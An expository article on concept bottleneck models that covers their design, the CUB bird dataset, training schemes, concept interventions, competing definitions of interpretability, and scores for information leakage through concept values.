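# Measuring the interpretability of concept bottleneck models: technical metrics and user understanding

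## How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, that makes predictions in two steps. Given a photograph of a bird, it first estimates a list of attributes that a person could name, such as wing colour or bill shape, and then predicts the species from that list alone. These attributes are called concepts, and the list is a bottleneck because the photograph can affect the prediction only through it. An ordinary image classifier predicts the species directly from the pixels, and the values it computes along the way are not labelled.

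Researchers built face and animal recognisers with this design in 2009, but networks trained end to end, directly from input to answer, soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with modern networks and gave it its present name, and most later work starts from its definitions. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on such models, and over 80% of those papers deal only with images.

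### From photograph to species

Take a photograph of a raven. Ravens and crows are both black birds with black bills, and Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, use the pair to show how one concept, size, can decide between two species. Write $x$ for the photograph, $c$ for the list of its true concept values (1 for present, 0 for absent) and $y$ for the true species. The model consists of two functions:

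- The concept encoder $g$ turns the photograph into predicted concepts, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. It is normally a deep network.
- The label predictor $f$ turns those concepts into a predicted species, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. It is often a single linear layer, which multiplies each concept by a weight and adds up the results.

With four concepts and invented numbers, the raven photograph might produce this:

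| Concept | Encoder's output | Weight for crow | Weight for raven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Black bill | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium size | 0.7 | 3 | 0 |
| Large size | 0.2 | 0 | 3 |

The crow score is 1.8 + 1.8 + 2.1 = 5.7 and the raven score is 1.8 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 4.2, so the model incorrectly predicts "crow". The table shows that the encoder caused the error by classifying a large bird as medium-sized, but it doesn't show why the encoder did so. The encoder is as opaque as any other deep network, and only the step from concepts to species is interpretable.

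### CUB, the usual test bed

Most experiments on these models use the same bird photographs, a data set called Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB). Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, counted the data sets in 123 papers published since 2020 and found CUB in 72 of them. The next most common, a collection of animal pictures, appeared in 22. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 species from the photo site Flickr and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label them. The labels cover 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 colours.

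Each attribute of each picture was labelled by only one worker, and the workers were not bird experts, so the raw labels are noisy. Koh and colleagues smoothed them by majority vote within each species, so all pictures of a species share the same concept values. If more than half of the crow pictures are labelled "black wings", every crow picture gets that label, even one in which the wings are out of sight. They also dropped attributes that held for fewer than ten species, which left 112. Later papers mostly copy this procedure.

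Caltech, which hosts the data set, warns that CUB's test images may overlap with those in ImageNet, a large image collection that many networks are first trained on. Koh and colleagues started their bird encoder from such a network, so error rates on CUB may be somewhat too low.

### Three ways to train it

Each training example needs a photograph, its concept labels and its species. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the truth, and training adjusts the model to make the loss small. Let $L_C$ be the sum of the losses on all the concepts, and $L_Y$ the loss on the species. Koh and colleagues compared three training procedures.

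Independent training fits the two parts separately, and the label predictor learns from the true concepts:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_C(g(x_i), c_i), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)$$

Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, then freezes it and fits the label predictor to the encoder's output, mistakes included:

$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{g}(x_i), \qquad \hat{f} = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y(f(\hat{c}_i), y_i)$$

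Joint training fits both parts at once, so that the predicted concepts $\hat{c}_i = g(x_i)$ and the predicted species $\hat{y}_i = f(\hat{c}_i)$ change together:

$$\min_{g,\,f} \; \left( \lambda \sum_i L_C(\hat{c}_i, c_i) + \sum_i L_Y(\hat{y}_i, y_i) \right)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count in joint training. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match the concepts. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. At values in between, the encoder's concept predictions may differ from the labels if that helps identify the species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which reused $\lambda = 0.01$ for CUB, notes that its results depend heavily on this choice.

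Koh and colleagues ran all three on CUB and on 36,369 knee x-rays. For the x-rays, the model uses ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The last column below gives the root mean square error on that scale.

| Training | Species error, CUB | Concept error, CUB | Severity error, x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
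| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by two to seven percentage points. Joint training recovered most of that loss.

### What passes through the bottleneck

The encoder's 0.7 for "medium size" can reach the label predictor in several forms. A hard concept is rounded, here to 1. A soft concept is passed as the probability, 0.7. A logit concept is passed as the log-odds, $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) also uses these names to indicate how the models are trained, independently for hard models and jointly for soft and logit models. Other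 papers use the names only for the number format.

Soft and logit models tend to be more accurate, partly because the decimals can carry information about the species that the concept itself does not contain (leakage). Hard models prevent most leakage but are less accurate. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute part of this lower accuracy to a separate cause, an encoder that treats concepts as independent. Their hard models draw many lists of zeros and ones from the encoder's probabilities and average the answers. If the encoder treats concepts as independent, some of those lists describe impossible animals. In the raven example, 14% of the draws (0.7 × 0.2) would be both medium and large, and 24% would be neither. To address this, they use an encoder that predicts the concepts one at a time, basing each prediction on the earlier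 ones.

Two variants let the bottleneck carry more information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the concept embedding model, in which the encoder produces two vectors for every concept, $\hat{c}^+$ for "present" and $\hat{c}^-$ for "absent", along with a probability $\hat{p}$. The label predictor receives the mixture $\hat{p}\,\hat{c}^+ + (1-\hat{p})\,\hat{c}^-$. During training, $\hat{p}$ is replaced with the true value a quarter of the time so that the model learns to respond to corrections. These models often match ordinary networks in accuracy, but their vectors can encode much more than whether a concept is present.

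A hybrid model adds unnamed units beside the named concepts to hold any other information that helps prediction. This raises accuracy, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that correcting the named concepts then barely changes the answer, presumably because the unnamed units still hold the old evidence. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a model that learns how named and unnamed units vary together, so that a correction to one shifts the others too.

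### Interventions, and the test without people

Correcting a concept is called an intervention. Someone replaces a predicted value with another, usually the true one, and the label predictor runs again without retraining. In the raven example, a user who sees that the bird is large sets "large size" to 1 and "medium size" to 0. The crow score drops to 3.6 and the raven score rises to 6.6, so the prediction changes from crow to raven. In a logit model, a "yes" with probability 1 corresponds to infinite log-odds, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the values seen in training for "yes" and the 5th for "no".

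The experiments simulated a radiologist or birdwatcher correcting the model's errors, using a program instead of people. The program, called an oracle, replaced predicted concepts with their stored labels. On the x-rays, it replaced concepts in a fixed order, starting with those that had helped most on separate validation data. Replacing two of the ten concepts cut the severity error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On CUB, the program replaced whole groups of concepts in random order. All the wing colours were replaced together, for instance, because a person who identifies the wing colour also rules out the other options. Species error also fell substantially, but only after several groups had been replaced.

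How much corrections helped depended on how the model was trained. With every concept replaced, the independent x-ray model did best, although it had done slightly worse than the others without corrections. Its label predictor had been trained on true concepts, which the corrections now supplied. The joint CUB model, the most accurate of the three without corrections, did not improve with them. A version that used probabilities instead of logits did improve, but it started with a higher error (22.4% against 19.9%). On the x-rays, a joint model with $\lambda$ lowered to 0.01 got slightly worse when the program supplied the true concepts. A linear label predictor, though easier to read, also benefited less from corrections than a small neural network did, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. They concluded that accuracy on labels and concepts is not enough to predict how well a model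 will respond to corrections.

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) also used simulation, in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, to measure the effort involved. When concepts were corrected in random order, halving the species error on CUB took 43 concepts, or 11 of the 28 groups. Starting with the concepts the encoder was least certain about reduced this to 12 concepts, or 7 groups. Correcting every concept reduced the error to zero.

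That zero is largely due to the majority vote. Every raven picture carries the same stored list, so the full list effectively describes the species, and the oracle supplies it without error. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic for much the same reason. The usual procedure can also raise the error, because it sets a body part's concepts to 0 when the part is out of sight. A black tern with hidden wings is then recorded as not having black wings. When Shin and colleagues applied the procedure to pictures on which the encoder had made no mistakes, where it should change nothing, the error rose to more than seven times its starting level.

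These tests had no human participants, so no one looked at a picture to judge whether a concept was wrong or decided which one to fix. The results show that the label predictor makes good use of correct values once it has them. They don't show whether people would supply such values, or whether people would do better with the model than without it. Koh and colleagues wrote that settling this would take careful human studies. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and Marconato, 2026) is one such later study, with 705 participants.

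### What the design promises and what it assumes

Knab and colleagues list three benefits that set these models apart from ordinary networks. The first is explanation, because a user can see which concepts the encoder found and, if the label predictor is simple enough, how each one affected the answer. The second is correction by intervention. The third is debugging, because a developer can tell a faulty encoder from a faulty label predictor. For example, the encoder needs work if it yields "medium size" for the raven photograph, but the label predictor's weights need work if the encoder yields "large size" and the answer is still "crow".

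All of this assumes that the concept list contains everything in the photograph that bears on the species. Formally, $y$ must be independent of $x$ once $c$ is known, or $I(y; x \mid c) = 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If size is removed from the raven's list, the assumption fails, because crow and raven then have identical concepts and no label predictor can tell them apart using the true concept values.

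*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy problem to show how severe leakage can be. Three independent concepts are each true half the time, and the label is "yes" when at least two of them are true. A model that is given only two of the concepts can determine the label when they agree, but can only guess when they disagree, which happens half the time. Its best possible accuracy is therefore 75%. The paper reports results as AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case. A network given the true values of two concepts scored 0.875. A jointly trained soft model with the same two concepts scored 0.999, which it could only do through leakage.

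Havasi and colleagues turned the assumption into a completeness score:

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

The numerator is the information the concepts give about the label, and the denominator is the information the concepts and input give together. A score of 1 means the input adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts give. In the toy problem, assuming the input determines the label, the two visible concepts give half a bit of the one bit needed, so $C$ is 0.5.

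Outside toy problems, concept lists are usually incomplete, because nobody knows in advance which concepts a task requires and each additional one costs money to label. CUB's list of 112 concepts is an exception, and the majority vote helped make it complete. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images, Shin and colleagues corrected every available concept and still had an error of about 29%. To study incomplete lists on CUB's bird images, researchers have to remove concepts, as Marcou and colleagues did when they cut the list from 112 to 22. Removing concepts can change how a model responds to corrections as well as how accurate it is. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that several models gained nothing from corrections on an incomplete CUB but did gain from them on the full list, though less than a model trained independently.

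## Why interpretability has no agreed definition

Researchers build concept bottleneck models to be interpretable, but Knab and colleagues found no commonly accepted definition of interpretability in the papers they surveyed. Some researchers look for concepts that keep one meaning across images, some for answers that improve after corrections, and some for explanations short enough to inspect. They often don't state which definition they are using.

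Instead of defining interpretability, most papers report proxy metrics, which a program can compute without users. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* lists the three most common: the accuracy of the final answers, the accuracy of the concepts, and how much the answers improve when the model receives the true concepts. More specialised metrics test for consistency, leakage or grounding (whether a concept responds to the right evidence). Knab and colleagues point out that these metrics measure technical properties of the bottleneck, not what users understand. User studies are scarce, and they often examine whether concept names are meaningful rather than whether people can use the explanations to make decisions or find faults.

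Changing the definition of interpretability can reverse a comparison between two models. Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped a linear label predictor less than they helped a small neural network. The linear predictor would therefore be preferable if interpretability meant having readable weights, but not if it meant improving in response to corrections.

Explainability research more broadly has the same problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on the field's foundations, surveyed 34 researchers, who together named 40 methods in six classes of explanation. It found no consensus on what an explanation is, and it also describes the word "concept" as underspecified.

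### One word, several properties

Zachary Lipton made the classic argument that interpretability has no agreed definition in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). People want interpretable models for different reasons, including trust, fairness and the hope of learning about causes, and they use the word for different properties. Lipton divided these properties into two groups. A model is transparent if people can understand how it works. It has post-hoc interpretability if people can extract useful information from it after training, such as a verbal explanation or a similar example, even if they can't see how it works.

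Transparency comes in three forms. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and intermediate value has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether anyone can prove it will reach a good solution.

A concept bottleneck model has these properties only in part. A person can simulate the label predictor in the raven example by hand, since it has only four concepts and two species. The same kind of predictor for all of CUB has 112 concepts and 200 species, which makes 22,400 weights. Each weight is still readable, but nobody could work through them all for one photograph in reasonable time. The predictor is decomposable only if the input labelled "medium size" really represents medium size, which depends on the encoder. The encoder is a deep network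 and is neither simulatable nor decomposable.

### Three levels of evaluation

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim took a more practical approach in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They defined interpretability loosely, as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and concentrated on how to test it. They distinguished three levels of evaluation, which apply to concept bottleneck models as follows:

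| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The intended users, doing their real task | Radiologists grade knee x-rays with and without the model's concepts, and researchers compare their errors |
| Human-grounded | Any people, doing a simplified task | Volunteers see the concept values and weights for a bird photograph and guess which species the model will choose |
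| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program replaces predicted concepts with true ones and records how far the error falls |

Koh and colleagues ran the third kind of test. The radiology example would come closest to what a hospital wants to know, but it is expensive and needs careful controls. If the radiologists improved, the model's severity estimate alone might explain it, so a third group would have to see the estimate without the concepts.

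Functionally grounded tests use proxies instead of human participants, which makes them inexpensive and repeatable. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered them most appropriate for kinds of model that had already passed tests with people, because only tests with people can show that a proxy tracks understanding. Research on concept bottleneck models has produced many proxies but few human studies to check them against.

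### Tracing an answer to its concepts

Several groups have since proposed more exact definitions. Parisini and colleagues call a concept bottleneck model interpretable if its output can be "deterministically and uniquely traced" to the activation levels of semantically meaningful concepts. A hard model with well-learned concepts would meet this definition, but a soft model that leaks would not, because its output depends partly on information that the concept names don't describe.

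Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy concepts describes. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then also alter this hidden information, so the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

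Parisini and colleagues mention the clinician in their motivation but not in their definition, which requires that a trace exists but not that anyone can follow it. They test interpretability by measuring performance under corrections, which they call the only robust indicator, and they judge their own leakage scores by how well the scores predict that performance. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, this is a functionally grounded test. The definition also does not say what makes a concept "semantically meaningful", or to whom.

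### Alignment with the factors behind the data

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, tried to make that part precise. They assume that a set of underlying factors generates each image. For a drawing of a simple shape, the factors might be its position, size and rotation. They further assume that people understand some of these factors. A model's concepts are then interpretable if they are aligned with the factors people understand, which requires two things:

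- Disentanglement: each concept depends on only one factor. A unit that mixes size with wing colour fails.
- Monotonicity: as the factor increases, the concept's value moves steadily in one direction. A unit that is high for medium birds and low for both small and large ones depends only on size, but nobody could read the size from it.

In symbols, $z_j = \mu_j(g_{\pi(j)})$, where $z_j$ is the model's value for concept $j$, $g_{\pi(j)}$ is the one factor it depends on, and $\mu_j$ is a function that only rises or only falls.

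To measure alignment, Marconato and colleagues adapted an existing score called DCI. They fit a linear model that predicts the true factors from the learned concepts, then check how widely each concept's weights are spread. In the score's standard form, let $p_{ji}$ be the share of concept $j$'s weight that goes to factor $i$, $\rho_j$ the concept's share of all the weight, and $n$ the number of factors:

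$$D = \sum_j \rho_j \left(1 + \sum_i p_{ji} \log_n p_{ji}\right)$$

With two factors, a concept that puts all its weight on size scores 1, and one that divides its weight equally between size and wing colour scores 0. A split of 90% to 10% scores about 0.53, so even modest mixing lowers the score. Because the fitted model is linear, the score can also be lower for a concept that follows its factor monotonically but not linearly.

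GlanceNets are concept bottleneck models trained for alignment. They learn to reconstruct the image as well as predict its label, using extra units to hold the other information needed for reconstruction. The label predictor does not use these units. Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with ordinary concept bottleneck models on three image collections, varying the share of training images with labelled factors from 1% to 100%. GlanceNets had the higher alignment score in 13 of 15 comparisons, with similar accuracy.

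A second experiment tested for leakage. The models learned two concepts, "4" and "5", from handwritten images of only those digits. The experimenters then used the two concept values to classify all the other digits as odd or even. These concepts should not help classify other digits, so a model without leakage would be right half the time. The experimenters defined leakage as $2\,|\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. Leakage was about 28% for the ordinary model, which corresponds to 64% accuracy, and about 2% for the GlanceNet.

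The GlanceNet's low score came from a separate component that rejects unfamiliar images. It rejects an image if the concept values lie too far from those typical of the training classes, or if the model reconstructs the image badly. The component rejected about 85% of the test digits, and the experimenters gave each rejected image a random label, which pushes the leakage score towards zero. Without the component, leakage rose to about 30%, slightly more than in the ordinary model. In a similar test with simple shapes, where the label depended on a position that had barely varied in training, leakage was 98% in the GlanceNet without the component and 80% in the ordinary model. Rejecting unfamiliar images is a sensible precaution, but it does not remove leaked information from the concept values. The results also show that training for alignment on familiar images does not prevent leakage on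 unfamiliar ones.

The only part of this definition that concerns users is the assumption that they understand certain factors. Marconato and colleagues chose those factors from the data sets' annotations and did not require users to confirm the choice.

### Alignment with one person's vocabulary

The same three researchers, Marconato, Passerini and Teso, criticised this assumption a year later in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023). They argue that a model's concepts should match the vocabulary of a particular person, not the factors that generate the data. The two can differ greatly. For example, the biological processes that ripen an apple affect how it looks, but most people know only that ripe apples are red. A colour-blind person can't distinguish some wavelengths that shape an image. Vocabulary also varies between people, so a doctor may need the term "intraepithelial"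 in an explanation, but the patient wouldn't understand it.

They explain alignment with a thought experiment about naming. A person has a knob for each of their own concepts and can watch the model's internal values. The person turns the knob for size and sees which values change. If only one value changes, and always in the same direction, the person can safely call it "size". If several knobs change the same value, no name fits it. The same two formal conditions now apply to the step from the person's concepts to the model's.

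Marconato and colleagues recommend measuring the conditions separately. An existing robustness score can test whether a concept stays fixed when unrelated factors change, and a rank correlation can test whether larger changes in a factor produce larger changes in the concept. Neither measure suits concepts that affect one another, as temperature affects the colour of hot metal. The researchers leave that case to future work.

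Both measures also need labels from the person in question. CUB can't provide them, because its majority-vote labels reflect nobody's vocabulary in particular.

Marconato and colleagues state that even perfect alignment would not guarantee understanding. A person may be inattentive, confused or overloaded with information, and the way an interface presents an explanation matters about as much as its content. Perfect alignment is also not strictly necessary. People communicate well enough without agreeing exactly on what words mean, and a concept that never appears in an explanation doesn't need to be aligned. How much mismatch is acceptable depends on the application.

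### Predicting the model's answer

A person can agree with a model about every concept and still not know what it will conclude from them. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, therefore define interpretability through inference. Let $m$ be the model, $h$ the person's own way of reaching an answer, and $\tau$ a translation from the model's terms into the person's. The model is interpretable to that person if, for every input $x$,

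$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))$$

They call this property inference equivariance, which means that two routes give the same answer. In the raven example, one route runs the label predictor and translates its output into the word "crow". The other translates the concept values into "black wings, black bill, medium size", and the person works out the label from that description. If the person also answers "crow", the routes match for that photograph, even though the bird is a raven.

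The result depends on what $h$ represents. Suppose the input is the photograph itself, and the model outputs "crow" when a birdwatcher recognises a raven. If $h$ is the birdwatcher's own judgment of the species, the routes disagree, and every such mistake makes the model less interpretable to an expert. This confuses interpretability with accuracy. If $h$ is instead the birdwatcher's prediction of the model's answer, a model with predictable mistakes can pass. The second reading better fits the informal definitions that Barbiero and colleagues set out to formalise, and it matches the guessing task in Doshi-Velez and Kim's human-grounded level.

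This definition centres on the user and makes interpretability a matter of degree, since the two routes may agree on some inputs and not on others. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025), an earlier statement of the idea, warns that agreement on some inputs may not extend to others. Checking every input is usually impossible. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible images of only 100 black-or-white pixels.

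Concepts can reduce the number of combinations a person would have to check. Four hard concepts give only 16. This works only if the concept list is complete, which real lists rarely are. Even then, CUB's 112 concepts allow $2^{112}$ combinations in theory, more than the 100 pixels do. The label predictor must also be simple enough for a person to understand without checking every combination, and Barbiero and colleagues recommend building it from small parts that each use few concepts.

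A model's answers can also match a person's when its concepts don't. For example, an encoder might label large birds "medium" and medium birds "large", while the label predictor's weights are swapped to match. The model still identifies the species correctly, and anyone who has worked out the swap can predict every answer, although both concept names are wrong. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, and only extra information, such as concept labels, can rule it out. Barbiero and colleagues themselves describe their definition as "not universal".

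### Definitions from 2026

In January 2026, much the same group revised the proposal in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026). They conclude that a user's ability to predict a model's output is essential but not enough, and they add three conditions. The model must discard irrelevant detail while keeping what the task requires, its concepts must mean what the user means by them, and its reasoning must take a form the user can follow.

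The last condition depends on the user. Suppose a model tends to answer "yes" when exactly one of two features is present. A student who thinks only in weighted sums can't reproduce this, because no two weights and threshold give "yes" when either feature is present alone and "no" when both or neither are present. A researcher who adds a penalty for both features being present can reproduce it, so the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

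Barbiero and colleagues use this dependence to answer Murphy (2023), who holds that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. They reply that a definition can be mathematical and still refer to a particular user, as three of their four conditions do. But they take the forms of reasoning available to that user as given, so someone would still have to find out what real students and radiologists can follow.

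By June, the conditions had changed again. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, describe a "bounded formal user", an idealised person with a fixed vocabulary and limited capacity for calculation. For such a user, a model is interpretable if it meets three requirements:

- It agrees with the user about which of two objects has more of a concept.
- Its output changes only when its concepts change.
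- It combines the concepts in a way the user can manage.

In their comparison of methods, an ordinary concept bottleneck model and a GlanceNet both meet the second and third requirements by design and only encourage the first through training. Concept embedding models, whose vectors can carry extra information, fail the second and third.

Taken literally, these requirements would still let some leaky models pass. Suppose a user sorts birds into large and not large, and the encoder outputs 0.95 for large ravens, 0.85 for other large birds and 0.1 for the rest. The encoder ranks every large bird above every bird that is not large, as the user does, and a linear label predictor that uses only such values meets the other two requirements. But the exact values also reveal which large birds are ravens. Parisini and colleagues would call this leakage and consider the model less interpretable because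 of it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* objects that nobody can test such a judgment without first choosing a definition of interpretability, and in this example the judgment depends on the definition.

Barbiero and colleagues distinguish the questions about interpretability that mathematics can settle from those it can't. Once someone has fixed the requirements, the degree to which a model meets them is a formal property that can be calculated without a user study. The choice of requirements depends on the user and the task. A claim that people can predict or correct the model on new inputs is empirical, and user studies could prove it wrong. In their own experiments with small language models, Barbiero and colleagues assessed only formal properties, checking agreement on 623 concepts against automatically extracted labels rather than human judgments.

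Other recent definitions differ from this one. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats interpretability mainly as a feature of a model's mathematical form, independent of the data and of subject knowledge. On that view, renaming "black wings" to "unit 7" would leave a label predictor just as interpretable, even though the new name would make the explanation useless to someone trying to identify a bird.

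*GFGE* (October 2026) avoids the conflict by defining the two ideas separately. It defines a model's interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the structures or mechanisms relevant to a question, and an explanation's interpretability as the degree to which its recipient can understand it in context. A developer might understand every weight in a skin-disease model while a patient is unable to understand its list of concepts. Neither definition guarantees that the explanation is faithful to the model or benefits the user, and *GFGE* leaves both to separate evaluation.

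## Scores for information leakage

Early work on leakage attributed it to joint training, which trains the encoder to pass on any information that helps the label predictor. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) therefore recommended training the encoder without the labels. That same year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that an encoder trained this way can still leak.

### Telling odd from even with useless concepts

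The clearest test by Mahinpei and colleagues used handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image. A label predictor given those true values could only guess, and would be right half the time. They trained the encoder on the concepts alone, froze it, and then trained a label predictor on the probabilities it produced. This predictor was right 69% of the time.

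The extra information came from the decimals in the encoder's probabilities. The probability for "four" depends on how far an image is from the boundary between fours and other digits, so it also reflects where the image lies relative to the other images. This probability correlated at −0.72 with the first principal component, the direction in which the images vary most. That component alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

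Leakage can occur even when the concepts have no meaning. In another test, Mahinpei and colleagues made random cuts through the space of pixel values and labelled each image by the side it fell on. As they added more of these concepts, accuracy at telling odd digits from even ones approached the 99% achieved by a network trained directly on the pixels. Hard versions of the random concepts also became more predictive, though always less so than soft ones.

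Two obvious remedies for leakage failed. The first was an extra, unlabelled unit that could hold a missing concept. In the toy problem where the label depends on three concepts and the model is given two, this unit did not reliably capture the third. Without the extra unit, each of the two named concept values predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. The second remedy was to train the concept values to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated values can still depend on one another, and the leakage remained.

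A model's label accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its concepts matter for the task. In a small synthetic problem, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy, while the encoder's raw outputs predicted it with 95.9%. Converting those outputs to probabilities, with the concepts and labels unchanged, lowered accuracy to 89.5%.

### Why concept accuracy misses it

Concept accuracy measures only whether a value falls on the correct side of a threshold, usually 0.5. The leaked information is in other details of the value, which concept accuracy does not measure.

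Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. Let $z_j$ be the value the encoder computes for concept $c_j$. Training rewards the encoder when $z_j$ makes $c_j$ predictable, which amounts to increasing $I(z_j; c_j)$. It does not penalise any other information in $z_j$. In the worst case, $z_j$ could encode the entire photograph and still give the right answer about the concept. A real bottleneck would also require

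$$I(z_j; x \mid c_j) = 0$$

In words, once someone knows whether the bird has black wings, the value for "black wings" should reveal nothing more about the photograph.

The same paper proposes the minimal concept bottleneck model, which adds a penalty for breaking this condition. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the value towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. For example, all birds with black wings should then get about the same value for that concept.

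To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some factors from the concept list and calculated how much of the uncertainty about each one the concept values removed, beyond what the true concepts removed. On computer-drawn 3D shapes, an ordinary model's values removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about floor and wall colour, which were relevant to the label. They also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, so an encoder can leak information that is irrelevant to the label. Every model in this test had a concept accuracy of 100%.

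At its strongest setting, the penalty reduced both figures to zero, but label accuracy also fell from 100% to about 30%, because the remaining concepts carry little information about the label. The remedy had much less effect on photographs. On CUB, with 15 groups of attributes withheld, the figure fell from 3.8% to 2.4%, each with a margin of about one point, and species accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. Most of the evidence that the remedy works therefore comes from artificial images, though the argument about the training objective doesn't depend on the remedy.

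### An example with two concepts

A problem with two concepts is small enough to calculate by hand. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be independent and each present half the time, and let the label be "yes" when at least one is present ($y = c_1 \text{ OR } c_2$). Suppose the encoder outputs 0.9 for a concept that is present. For an absent concept it outputs 0.4 if the label is "yes" and 0.1 if the label is "no". The four cases are equally likely:

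| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $y$ | Output for concept 1 | Output for concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model predicts both concepts correctly in all four cases, so concept accuracy is 100%. But its output for concept 1 also reveals the label, which is "no" at 0.1 and "yes" at 0.4 or 0.9. The true value of concept 1 is not enough to determine the label, because the label could be either when $c_1$ is 0.

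Suppose the label predictor has learned to use only concept 1 and answers "yes" whenever its value is above 0.25, which is correct every time. A user then sets concept 1 to its true value, 0 or 1. When concept 1 is absent and concept 2 is present, the value drops from 0.4 to 0 and the answer changes from a correct "yes" to an incorrect "no". The other three answers stay the same, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, even though the user only confirmed the encoder's correct predictions of concept 1.

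### Oracle and niche impurity

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) proposed two scores for information leakage. Both test whether one concept's value can predict another's.

The oracle impurity score starts with a table of AUCs. For each pair of concepts, a small neural network tries to predict the true value of concept $j$ from the encoder's value for concept $i$. Call the table of results $\pi(\hat{c}, c)$. A second table, $\pi(c, c)$, repeats the exercise with true values as inputs, because real concepts often do predict one another. With $k$ concepts, the score is

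$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert \pi(\hat{c}, c) - \pi(c, c) \rVert_F$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means the encoder's values predict other concepts exactly as well as the true values do.

In the two-concept example, an output of 0.1 or 0.4 for concept 1 reveals the value of concept 2, but an output of 0.9 gives no information about it. The best possible AUC for predicting concept 2 from this output is 0.875, compared with 0.5 from the true value of concept 1. The AUCs are the same for predicting concept 1 from concept 2. Each output also predicts its own concept perfectly, so the score is $\sqrt{0.375^2 + 0.375^2} \approx 0.53$.

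The niche impurity score looks for information spread over several concepts. For each concept, it discards all encoder values whose correlation with that concept exceeds a threshold $\beta$, then tests how well a network can predict the concept from the rest. Averaging the AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

$$\text{NIS} = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{NI}_i(\beta)\, d\beta$$

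where $\text{NI}_i(\beta)$ is the AUC for concept $i$. A result of 0.5 means the remaining values predict nothing, and 1 means they predict everything.

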